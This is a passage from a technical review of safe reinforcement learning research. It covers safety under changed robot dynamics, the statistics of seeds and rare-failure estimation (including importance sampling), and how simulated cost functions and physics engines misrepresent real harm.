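$$\text{forgetting} = R_{\text{end}} - R_{\text{back}} .$$

*Normalised forgetting* divides forgetting by how much the agent had learned, measured as the gap between its initial and final returns. If an intact half-cheetah improves from 0 to 2,000 and starts at 1,500 after a period without its back leg, its forgetting is 500 and its normalised forgetting is 0.25. A negative value means that the agent performed better when it came back to a condition than when it left. For the arm, Coursey and colleagues use the success rate instead of return.

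The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over all conditions and five seeds. Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues' own method, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalises changes to network weights that were important under earlier conditions (a technique called *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC).

| Method | Half-cheetah return | Normalised forgetting | Half-cheetah total cost | Arm success rate | Arm total cost |
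|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

On the half-cheetah, CPO cut total cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Coursey and colleagues see a tension between staying safe and remembering. These results only partly support this, because PPO with a PID-controlled penalty was also far safer than plain PPO and forgot no more than plain PPO did. CPO differs from the other methods in its underlying algorithm (TRPO instead of PPO), its network size and its learning rate, and any of these could explain the forgetting.

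Total cost is the sum of the costs logged while training on a condition, divided by the number of times the agent visited that condition. The totals are too small to be counts of unsafe steps. PPO's total with all legs intact was 20,007, but its half-cheetah ended up running at 3.9 metres per second or more, well over the speed limit, and a million steps at that speed would include hundreds of thousands of unsafe ones. Each logged value is probably the average cost per episode over a stretch of training. If each stretch lasted 20,000 steps, as in the *CSPO* experiments, PPO averaged about 400 unsafe steps per episode on the intact robot and CPO about 17, which is within the cost limit of 25.

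An average over a whole stage can hide what happens just after the change. In the cost curves that Coursey and colleagues compare, violations rose at the start of new stages for every method shown, including CPO and Safe EWC, even though the limit stayed the same. On the arm, CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button and jumped again at the second such switch, so CPO had evidently not retained what it had learned about the mug.

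The definition of forgetting above doesn't capture this because it covers only return. The same calculation would work for cost, as the average cost when the agent comes back to a condition minus the average cost at the end of its previous visit.

Coursey and colleagues also tried to preserve safe behaviour by protecting mainly the network weights associated with low cost. This reduced total cost on the half-cheetah only slightly, to 6,294 from 6,423 with ordinary EWC. In another test, they kept ordinary EWC and added the cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. Every reported figure was identical to ordinary EWC's, presumably because a recorded cost doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss gives the network nothing to learn from. Safe EWC's low cost therefore seems to come mostly from the penalty in its reward.

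### When failing to learn looks like safety

The method with the lowest total cost on the arm succeeded on about 1% of attempts. Its cost may have been low because the arm rarely reached for the tap and so had little chance of tipping the mug. Its success rate on old tasks changed by at most about one percentage point. Dividing this change by an almost equally small amount of learning gave a normalised forgetting of −0.62, which would normally suggest a large improvement on those tasks.

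But a method can fail at a task and still have a high cost. On the button task, PPO-Lag succeeded 28% of the time and had a total cost of 121,709. PPO, which ignores cost, succeeded every time and had the lowest total of any method, at 4,296. These totals vary enormously between seeds, but they suggest that an arm with good control can press the button without going near the mug, and that one with poor control may knock it over.

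The cost limit may have made the arm tasks harder than Coursey and colleagues intended. The limit of 25 applies to the total cost over an episode of 500 steps, so one step with the mug tilted by 25 degrees reaches it, and the average tilt has to stay below 0.05 degrees. They kept this limit because they thought a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. Such a strict limit could alone explain why PPO-Lag and the PID method hardly learned. If the logged values are again averages over 20,000 steps, even the PID method had an episodic cost of about 180, seven times the limit.

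Losing a leg can also make a robot look safer. PPO's total cost on the half-cheetah fell from 20,007 with all legs to 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front one. The damaged robot couldn't run fast enough to break the speed limit very often, so the speed-limit tasks are a weak test of whether an agent still satisfies its constraints after damage. The intact stages that follow a repair are a harder test, because the robot can again run fast enough to break the limit.

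### Training under action disturbances

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prepared agents in advance for a change in dynamics. They trained a *guide* in a simulator only to cover distance while keeping its cost within a limit. The guide then helped a second agent, the *student*, learn to reach goals under different dynamics. In each episode, the student acted until the first unsafe step, and then the guide took over. The student also earned reward for acting like the guide when its own cost was above the limit.

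During the guide's training, Zubia and colleagues disturbed its actions. If the guide chooses action $a$, the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is either random noise or the choice of an adversary that tries to raise the cost, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (A third method rewards the guide for acting unpredictably.) The idea is that a heavier robot responds less than expected to the throttle, much as if something had altered the command. A guide that has learned to leave room for altered commands should therefore cope better with extra mass. The analogy is imperfect, since random noise partly cancels out over many steps and extra mass doesn't.

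Zubia and colleagues prove that, for some distance $\delta$, if the guide is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the simulator's, it is also safe under every dynamics the target might have. They assume that the simulator and the target have the same actions, that the target's states can be translated into the simulator's without losing safety information, and that the target's possible dynamics differ by a bounded amount.

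The theorem's condition is demanding. The proof sets $\delta$ to the distance of the farthest possible target, so the guide must already be safe in a region that contains every possible target. The proof does not determine how much noise achieves this. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that no general formula links $\alpha$ to $\delta$, and that a safe policy may not exist for a large $\delta$. The theorem also covers only the guide acting alone, whereas in practice the student acts first.

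In the experiments, a small steerable robot moved among obstacles in three layouts. Zubia and colleagues tested each guide under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both values ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The table gives the highest average cost across those combinations for guides trained with random noise.

| Noise strength $\alpha$ | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25) |
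|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

In the simplest layout, the guide failed badly in the worst case without noise, but stayed within its cost limit when trained with noise of 0.23 or 0.29. Of the 36 guides trained with random noise or an adversary, only those two succeeded. In the two harder layouts, no guide kept even its average cost over the 64 combinations within the limit. Noise still reduced the worst-case cost with five hazards, in some cases by almost 90%, but four of the six noise levels increased it in the most crowded layout. As Zubia and colleagues point out, the table doesn't show which noise level is best, because each entry comes from a single batch of guides.

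A safe guide also didn't ensure a safe student. Zubia and colleagues measure the *safety jump-start*, the percentage change in first-epoch cost compared with a student that learns from scratch. For students with a deterministic policy, guides trained with random noise cut this cost by between 75% and 92%, averaged over the 64 combinations.

For students with a random policy, the guides usually reduced cost by a smaller amount on average. In the worst combination, however, every guide raised the student's cost, by between 19% and 264%. The worst of 64 noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the effect, but averaging the worst tenth also showed an increase for every guide. Even the guide with a worst-case cost of only 3 in the simplest layout nearly tripled the student's cost under the least favourable dynamics.

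Zubia and colleagues got their best result in the five-hazard layout with a heavy, slippery robot (1.5 times the mass and half the friction). A student whose guide was trained at noise of 0.29 was almost completely safe from the first epoch and did much better than one with an undisturbed guide. They chose this combination because it was the hardest for the average guide, but it wasn't the hardest for this one. Across all 64 combinations, this guide's worst jump-start was a 56% reduction for deterministic students and an 86% increase for random ones. The full results for random noise and adversaries include no undisturbed guide, so it is unclear how often the disturbances improved the student's safety.

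### Comparing the three designs

Kwon and colleagues' design tests most directly whether safety in training carries over, because the policies stay fixed and are tested on patients not used in training. Coursey and colleagues' design is better for finding temporary violations and lost knowledge, but it mixes the effect of the damage with that of continued learning. Only Zubia and colleagues varied the size of the change systematically, so their design is the most useful for finding how large a change makes a policy unsafe.

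Together, the results are fairly strong evidence that meeting a limit under one set of dynamics doesn't ensure safety under another. The problem appeared in medical dosing and robotics, across many algorithms, with and without further learning. The evidence on remedies is much weaker. Shields, protected weights and training noise each helped in some settings but had little effect or did some harm in others, and nobody has compared them on the same task. They could also be combined. For example, *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies that train across randomised simulations and then keep learning safely on a real robot.

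The tasks differ in whether staying safe takes skill. A dosing policy that gives too little insulin after meals leaves the patient with high glucose, so an incompetent policy such as PCPO's looks dangerous there, but it would usually look safe in the speed-limit tasks. Losing skill after a change in dynamics would therefore count as a safety failure in insulin dosing but as an improvement in the speed-limit tasks. To test whether a policy still satisfies its constraints after a change, researchers need tasks in which the agent has to act well to stay safe, such as keeping a drone in position in a strong wind.

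They also need to know how well a policy can perform after the change. Kwon and colleagues could train a separate policy on each of the nine new patients and compare it with the transferred one. If CPO trained this way reached 87% time in range, the whole drop to 77% would be due to a failure to generalise. If it reached only 77%, the whole drop would be because the new patients are harder to treat.

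## Seeds, episode counts and rare violations

Kwon and colleagues measured the drop in time in range on new patients using three training runs and nine new patients per group. Different runs, different patients or another week of simulated meals would each have given somewhat different numbers. More data of one kind, such as simulated meals, doesn't make up for having too few training runs or patients, so a very large experiment can still be weak evidence.

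### Runs, episodes and disturbances

Training the same algorithm twice gives different policies, because the initial network weights, the exploration and the order of the data are partly random. A single trained policy also performs better in some episodes than in others. If the experimenter draws disturbances at random, such as ten friction values, a different draw would give different results.

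Suppose researchers train $S$ runs and test each under the same $K$ disturbances, with $n$ episodes for every combination. The variance of the overall mean cost is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{S K n},$$

where $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations between runs, disturbances and episodes. (This ignores the possibility that different runs struggle with different disturbances.) Raising $n$ shrinks only the last term.

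Without disturbances, and with $\sigma_R = 10$ and $\sigma_E = 40$, one run with 10,000 test episodes has a standard error of 10.0, almost all of it from variation between runs. Five runs with 100 episodes each have a standard error of 4.8 and use a twentieth as many test episodes.

A single training run also can't show how much runs differ. In the half-cheetah test by Rao and colleagues, one bad run out of five probably explains PPO-Lag's high mean cost. Someone who trained only once would most likely have got a safe policy, and a million test episodes would only have confirmed that it was safe.

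The number of training runs needed depends on what is being evaluated. A factory that installs one particular policy needs to test that policy over many episodes and disturbances, but doesn't need to know what other runs would have produced. Evaluating an algorithm, or a robot that will retrain after each fault, requires many training runs.

### How many runs are enough

The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean over $S$ runs, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

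$$\bar{X} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}},$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average score and $s$ the standard deviation across runs. The multiplier $t$ is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, intervals built this way contain the true mean in 95% of experiments.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly intervals narrow with more seeds. They trained all eight CRAX methods with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each task, and expressed the half-width of the interval (the part after the ±) as a percentage of the mean. The half-width averaged about 90% at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five, across all tasks and methods and both return and cost.

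They found little gain from using more than five seeds, but used ten for most experiments. At ten seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on two navigation tasks but still about 30% on three others, including the block-pushing task Point Push. In some runs on the hardest tasks, the agent never learns a useful policy, which keeps the interval wide even at 20 seeds.

A half-width of 22% is large for a safety claim. A learner with a mean cost of 23 would have an interval from about 18 to 28, which includes the usual limit of 25.

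Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On Point Push and a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader who saw only the three-seed results could not have known that this agreement was due to chance.

*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the vast majority of published safe reinforcement learning benchmarks gave only point estimates, such as a mean or median score, with no interval. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the consequences in ordinary reinforcement learning. When Agarwal and colleagues compared five-run scores on Atari games, adding random noise appeared to help in about half of all comparisons. Luck alone would produce about the same result, since either of two identical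 algorithms will be ahead half the time, however many runs there are. An interval on the difference is needed to show whether a lead reflects more than luck.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. It works well for return but is a bad choice for cost. In the half-cheetah example, it would discard the one dangerous run and give a cost near zero.

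Small differences are expensive to detect. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, the number of runs needed for each algorithm is about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_R^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma_R^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs are needed to detect a gain when the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per algorithm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. In CRAX, costs of 24.9 and 25.1 decided which method won one task. If mean cost has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, distinguishing those two costs would take about 390 runs of each method.

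### Settings that more seeds don't fix

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the settings that their algorithms share. One of these, PPO's clip parameter, limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. Its default of 0.3 came from a library whose settings were tuned for robots without safety constraints. Lowering it to 0.1 had a dramatic effect on Point Push:

| Method | Return at 0.3 | Return at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 |
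|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, had a return of 50.3 in the same sweep. It came last of the four, although it had ranked first on this task in the league table. Tuning helped FOCOPS too, but its best return in either sweep was 71.2, after longer training.

The sweep used three seeds on one of the tasks where three seeds gave a falsely narrow interval. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why three methods all more than doubled their return. The costs are less clear-cut, since under a strict limit of 25, PPO-Lag would pass and the other two would fail.

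Running 200 seeds at the default setting would have estimated a misleading comparison very precisely. A ranking is therefore no more reliable than the tuning behind it, and confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from tuning.

### When no violation occurs

If a policy finishes every test episode without a violation, its observed violation rate and standard deviation are both zero. The formula above then gives an interval of zero width, even though the true rate may be well above zero.

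A better bound follows from asking how likely a clean record would be. If each episode independently has a probability $p$ of containing a violation, the probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is very close to 3. For any higher $p$, the chance of seeing no violations would be below 5%.

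| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty episodes without a violation are thus compatible with a violation rate of one in seven episodes. Tomilin and colleagues score a policy on 128 episodes, which can't rule out a rate of one in 50 even if none has a violation. One observed violation raises the upper limit on the rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

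Counting steps instead of episodes makes the same evidence look stronger. Twenty clean episodes of 1,000 steps each are 20,000 steps without a violation, which gives an upper limit of 0.015% per step. But if steps are independent, an agent with that risk per step would still have a violation in 14% of its episodes.

The bound also applies to training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and reports that if none of them shows some outcome, the 95% interval for the probability that a new seed shows it is 0 to 7.1%. The upper end is higher than the 5.8% from the formula above because this interval is two-sided. Most studies in safe reinforcement learning use far fewer seeds. If all five runs in a study produce a safe policy, the formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of unsafe runs. If all ten do, the limit is 26%.

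### Episodes that share a policy or a disturbance

The bound requires independent episodes. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a policy that violates the constraint in every episode, and the rest produce policies that never violate it. A researcher who tests one run for 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of seeing no violations. The resulting upper limit of 0.03% is correct for that policy but far too low for the algorithm. With ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, the chance of seeing no violations is still 35%.

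The same happens if one policy faces ten friction values for 1,000 episodes each, and a tenth of all possible friction values would make it fail. A partial dependence is enough to cause trouble. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes that share a disturbance, and $m$ episodes share each one, then $N$ episodes are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $N = 10{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is only 99. Drawing a new friction value for every episode avoids the problem at no extra cost in a simulator.

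If researchers repeat conditions, they can compute the interval by resampling whole conditions instead of single episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 starting scenes and treated the three runs from one scene as a block, so the interval reflects 2,000 scenes, not 6,000 episodes. Its method failed 0.28 percentage points less often than the closest alternative, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

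### Intervals for the worst few per cent

With 128 test episodes, the mean cost of the worst 5% is an average over about six episodes. According to *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020), the error in a standard estimate of this kind comes from estimating both where the worst 5% begins and the average beyond that point.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate confidence bounds from earlier statistical work that need no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. Let $C_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge C_{(n)}$ be the episode costs from highest to lowest, $C_{(0)} = b$ the largest possible cost, $\alpha$ the tail share and $\eta = \sqrt{\ln 20 / (2n)}$. With 95% confidence, the true mean of the worst share $\alpha$ is at most

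$$b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \left(\alpha - \eta - \frac{j}{n}\right)_{+} \big(C_{(j)} - C_{(j+1)}\big) .$$

The term $\eta$ allows for the chance that the sample contains too few bad episodes. If $\eta$ is larger than $\alpha$, every term in the sum is zero and the upper limit is $b$, whatever the data. This happens with fewer than 600 episodes for the worst 5%, and with fewer than about 15,000 for the worst 1%. For example, if an episode's cost can be as high as 1,000, this method can't show from 500 episodes that the mean cost of the worst 5% is below 1,000. For the mean over all episodes ($\alpha = 1$), two episodes are enough for a limit below $b$.

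The allowance is also larger for the tail because the formula divides it by $\alpha$. With 10,000 episodes, it adds at most 12 to the upper limit on the overall mean, but up to 245 to the limit for the worst 5%. Reducing that 245 to 12 would take 400 times as many episodes.

These bounds are conservative because they must hold for every possible distribution. When no violations have been observed, the zero-violation bound is much tighter. After 10,000 episodes without a violation, it puts the share of episodes with a violation at no more than 0.03%, so the average cost of the worst 5% is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.0003 / 0.05 = 6$.

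Bootstrap intervals are a popular alternative. The researcher repeatedly resamples the observed episodes and records how much the estimate varies. But resampling can't produce a cost higher than any in the data. If a sample of 100 episodes from policy C in the earlier comparison contains none of its rare disasters, the bootstrap interval for the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes runs from 0 to 0, although the true mean is 400.

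### Estimating rare failures

If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, ordinary testing wastes nearly all its effort on episodes in which nothing happens. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If condition $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{episode } i \text{ fails}] .$$

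Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in 1% of flights, crashes in 10% of those flights and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary test flights would produce one crash on average, with a 37% chance of none. If the experimenter puts a strong gust into half the flights, about 50 of the 1,000 will crash. Each crash gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000 = 0.1\%$. Its standard error is about 14% of the true value. Over 50,000 ordinary flights would be needed for the same precision.

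The estimate is right on average only if $Q$ gives some probability to every condition in which the policy can fail. If the drone also crashes in heavy rain and the test never includes rain, those crashes are missing from the estimate and nothing in the data shows it. A test distribution that rarely produces some failures is almost as bad. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies poor coverage as a main way the method fails. A common precaution is to draw a small share of the test conditions at random from all possible conditions.

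The hard part is knowing which conditions are dangerous before seeing many failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an influential early solution, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues learned from weaker versions of the same agent. Their main example was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical final agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions fell far more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict the probability $f(x)$ of falling from starting pose $x$. They then sampled poses in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which gives the lowest variance when $f$ is accurate.

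Importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while ordinary testing needed 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Ordinary testing could not rank the 36 that never fell during it, but importance sampling could, and the agent it picked was more than three times as reliable. The approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to earlier versions, which seems plausible for a humanoid losing its balance but may not hold for an agent that has learned an entirely new strategy.

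He et al. give a recent example with a four-legged robot crossing simulated bumps and dips. The robot fails if it falls, takes a hard hit to the body or thighs, gets stuck or runs out of time. At each step, a network scores 10,000 possible terrain shapes for risk, and when the risk is high enough, the simulator draws mostly from the dangerous ones. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios $P/Q$ over its steps.

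He and colleagues estimated from about 120,000 episodes that the original policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000 and their improved policy 1.47 times in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about 43 failures of the original policy in that many episodes. The estimates are precise for these two policies, but the researchers didn't test how much the results vary between training runs.

Uneven weights make the data less informative. This effect is usually measured by the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i W_i)^2 / \sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is the weight of episode $i$. In a separate experiment where a robot arm moved a real banana onto a plate, 50 reweighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.4. The estimated failure rate was 3.7%, with a bootstrap interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. That interval may be too narrow, because a failure in an ordinary scene would carry a large weight and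 the bootstrap can't account for one that didn't occur in the 50 trials.

### Failures found by search

Some tests look for failures without estimating how common they are. Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor this way, by drawing many starting poses and running the one with the highest predicted risk. The median search took 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. That took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Getting a usable estimate of the failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one failure.

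Such a search is excellent for debugging, and a single failure disproves a claim that a policy never fails. But the share of searched episodes that fail is not the policy's failure rate. In the drone example, 5% of test flights crash, which is 50 times the true rate. In the data from He and colleagues, at least 681 of the original policy's episodes failed, or 0.57% of the total, which is about 16 times the reweighted estimate.

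A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Finding no failures in 10,000 search episodes doesn't justify an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, because the episodes aren't random draws from the conditions of normal use.

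### Whether rigorous comparison is affordable

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that most researchers can't do enough runs to compare algorithms properly. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a study of normal size would have concluded.

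With few seeds, bootstrap confidence intervals missed the true value more often than they should. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on these intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one algorithm clearly outperformed the others on every task. Published studies often use one to five seeds.

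They conclude that benchmarks shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm, and they recommend more *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from one major conference in 2022, 91% contained benchmarks and 35% contained such experiments.

Fast simulation on graphics processors partly solves the problem of running enough seeds. The two-week CRAX evaluation would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium, according to Tomilin and colleagues. If time grows in proportion to the number of seeds, running 100 seeds instead of ten would take about 20 weeks on one processor, or two weeks on ten processors, which is feasible for a well-funded laboratory. A thousand seeds would take nearly four years on one processor, so the upper end of what Jordan and colleagues call for is still impractical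 for most groups.

Speed helps much more with testing a finished policy. CRAX peaks at around a million simulated steps a second on its faster tasks. At that rate, three million episodes of 1,000 steps take about 50 minutes. If the policy never fails in those episodes, that is enough to show that it fails less than once in a million episodes under the simulated conditions. Plain random testing can now check for much rarer failures than it could in 2018, but importance sampling is still valuable for even rarer ones and for slower simulators.

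Jordan and colleagues seem right about overall rankings, since ten seeds can easily be too few to separate close results or make up for unequal tuning. Many useful questions take less computation to answer. For example, a researcher may suspect that a robot exceeds its cost limit after losing a leg because the penalty $\lambda$ rises too slowly. The researcher could record $\lambda$ and the cost around the time the leg is lost, then repeat the runs with a faster-rising penalty. If the effect is large, a dozen runs may be enough to see it.

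## What simulated safety tasks leave out or misrepresent

More seeds and episodes make the estimate of a simulated cost more precise, but they don't make that cost a better measure of harm. A confidence interval around an episodic cost of 20 reflects only the variation between runs of the same simulator. It leaves out errors in the cost formula, the physics model and the sensor model, because those errors are the same in every run.

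### From harm to a number

Hazards in Safety Gym are circles on the ground. Ray and colleagues call them non-physical because the robot can drive through them unhindered, although it incurs a cost while inside. CRAX has similar zones as well as solid obstacles. In its round zones, the cost increases towards the centre in proportion to $\max(0,\, 1 - d/r)$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the centre and $r$ is the zone's radius.

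Hazard zones that a robot can drive through create a conflict between reward and safety that a physical hazard might not. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one navigation episode for PPO and one for CRPO. PPO drove straight through the zones and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31. If the zones had been pits, PPO would have fallen into one early on, and an agent with no cost limit would soon have learned to avoid them for the sake of its reward. The zones are a better model of harm that doesn't stop the robot, such as driving over a flower bed.

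The cost function also gives very different events the same value. In the Safety Gym experiments, a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot nudges a vase, hits a moving obstacle or does both. The easier Goal tasks contain one vase, and the easier Push tasks one pillar, that the robot can hit without penalty. A robot could knock over that vase in every episode and still finish with a total cost of zero.

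A 0-or-1 cost ignores severity, so the half-cheetah receives the same cost at 3.21 metres per second as at 6, although its kinetic energy is 3.5 times as high at the faster speed. CRAX offers an optional cost that grows with the excess speed, and *V-OCBF* (2025) replaces the 0-or-1 signal with the margin between the limit and the current speed. Both are improvements, but injury also depends on the robot's mass, the part that makes contact and what it hits. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues call for force limits that depend on the region of contact, with some surfaces off limits.

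The speed limits are set at half of PPO's top speed, not by any measure of injury or damage. The limit is 0.74 metres per second for the one-legged hopper and 2.62 for the four-legged ant because PPO could make the ant run faster. An agent usually gets faster with more training, so a longer run would have made higher speeds count as "safe". Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives PPO's training length as a million steps, while *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives ten million.

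CRAX also lowers the half-cheetah's speed limit from 3.21 to 2.41 and then 1.60 metres per second as the difficulty level rises. A speed of 2 metres per second is therefore safe at the first two levels but unsafe at the third, although the robot and its surroundings are the same.

The usual cost limit of 25 is similarly arbitrary. It allows the half-cheetah 1.25 seconds of speeding in a 50-second episode, but allows the hopper only 0.2 seconds in an 8-second episode, because its time steps are shorter. In one of the robot-hand tasks that Ji and colleagues built, a finger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but turning it more than 10 incurs a cost. The task is a fair test of obeying a constraint, although turning the joint 11 degrees would not damage the hand.

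Two reasonable proxies for the same harm can move in opposite directions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) added a shield to a simulated driving agent. The shield measures risk by closeness to other vehicles, since collisions are rare in short simulations. The average collision rate across four driving tasks fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. Proximity risk, a measure of near-unsafe encounters, fell by between 70% and 98%.

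But the minimum distance to other vehicles or road boundaries also fell, by 17% to 36%, which on its own would suggest more dangerous driving. Tomashevskiy argues that the shield allows closer driving within acceptable limits and intervenes only before serious trouble. The drop in collisions is the most convincing of these results, because the shield chooses actions to reduce proximity risk, so it was likely to do well on that measure.

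Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing a cost, and that a mistake in either can produce an unsafe agent. They reply that people can teach an agent a cost function by example or by comparing behaviours, just as they can with a reward function. They also expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. This is a good argument for keeping cost separate from reward, but it doesn't address mistakes in the hand-written costs that most benchmarks use.

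### How a simulator computes a collision

A physics engine advances the world in small time steps. At each step it finds the bodies that touch or overlap, computes forces to keep them apart, and uses those forces to update speeds and positions. For perfectly rigid bodies, the contact force $f$ and the gap $g$ between two surfaces would have to satisfy

$$f \ge 0, \qquad g \ge 0, \qquad f g = 0 .$$

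In ideal rigid contact, bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only when they touch. With friction included, the usual equations are NP-hard, according to MuJoCo's documentation, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo therefore solves an easier problem in which contacts are slightly soft. Genesis World takes the same approach, accepting small, controlled violations of these contact rules in exchange for stability at large time steps, according to its documentation (*Rigid constraint model*).

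Softness matters for any safety limit on force. In the simplest model, a soft contact is a spring with stiffness $k$, and a body of mass $m$ that hits it at speed $v$ produces a peak force of

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{k m} .$$

With a mass of 1 kilogram, a speed of 1 metre per second and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 100 newtons. Quadrupling the stiffness doubles the force to 200 newtons. MuJoCo's contact model is more elaborate, but users can adjust its stiffness too. If they choose a value for numerical stability instead of measuring the real surface, that choice may determine whether a robot passes a force limit.

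MuJoCo also simplifies friction. A real foot on a uniform floor grips about equally well in every horizontal direction. The simpler of MuJoCo's two friction models replaces this circle of possible forces with a diamond, so a foot can slip diagonally at about 71% of the force it would resist along the contact's main axes. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, MuJoCo also wraps any non-convex mesh in a convex hull, which changes where collisions happen. For example, a robot's finger couldn't reach inside a bowl unless the designer built the bowl from several convex pieces.

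Whether a simulation conserves energy depends on the integration method. MuJoCo's page on its computation methods describes a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges with two integration methods, loses energy with a third, and conserves it well with a fourth.

### What the GPU engine omits

CRAX gets its speed from MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors and similar hardware. Tomilin and colleagues say that MJX's missing features, including certain types of rigid-body collision, limit the scenarios CRAX can express. According to MuJoCo's feature table, cylinders and ellipsoids in the JAX version of MJX collide only with other simple shapes, not with meshes and apparently not with boxes, which the engine treats as meshes. This version also has no flexible bodies such as cloth or soft tissue. A newer implementation for NVIDIA processors supports all the shapes and some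 flexible bodies, so these gaps may close soon.

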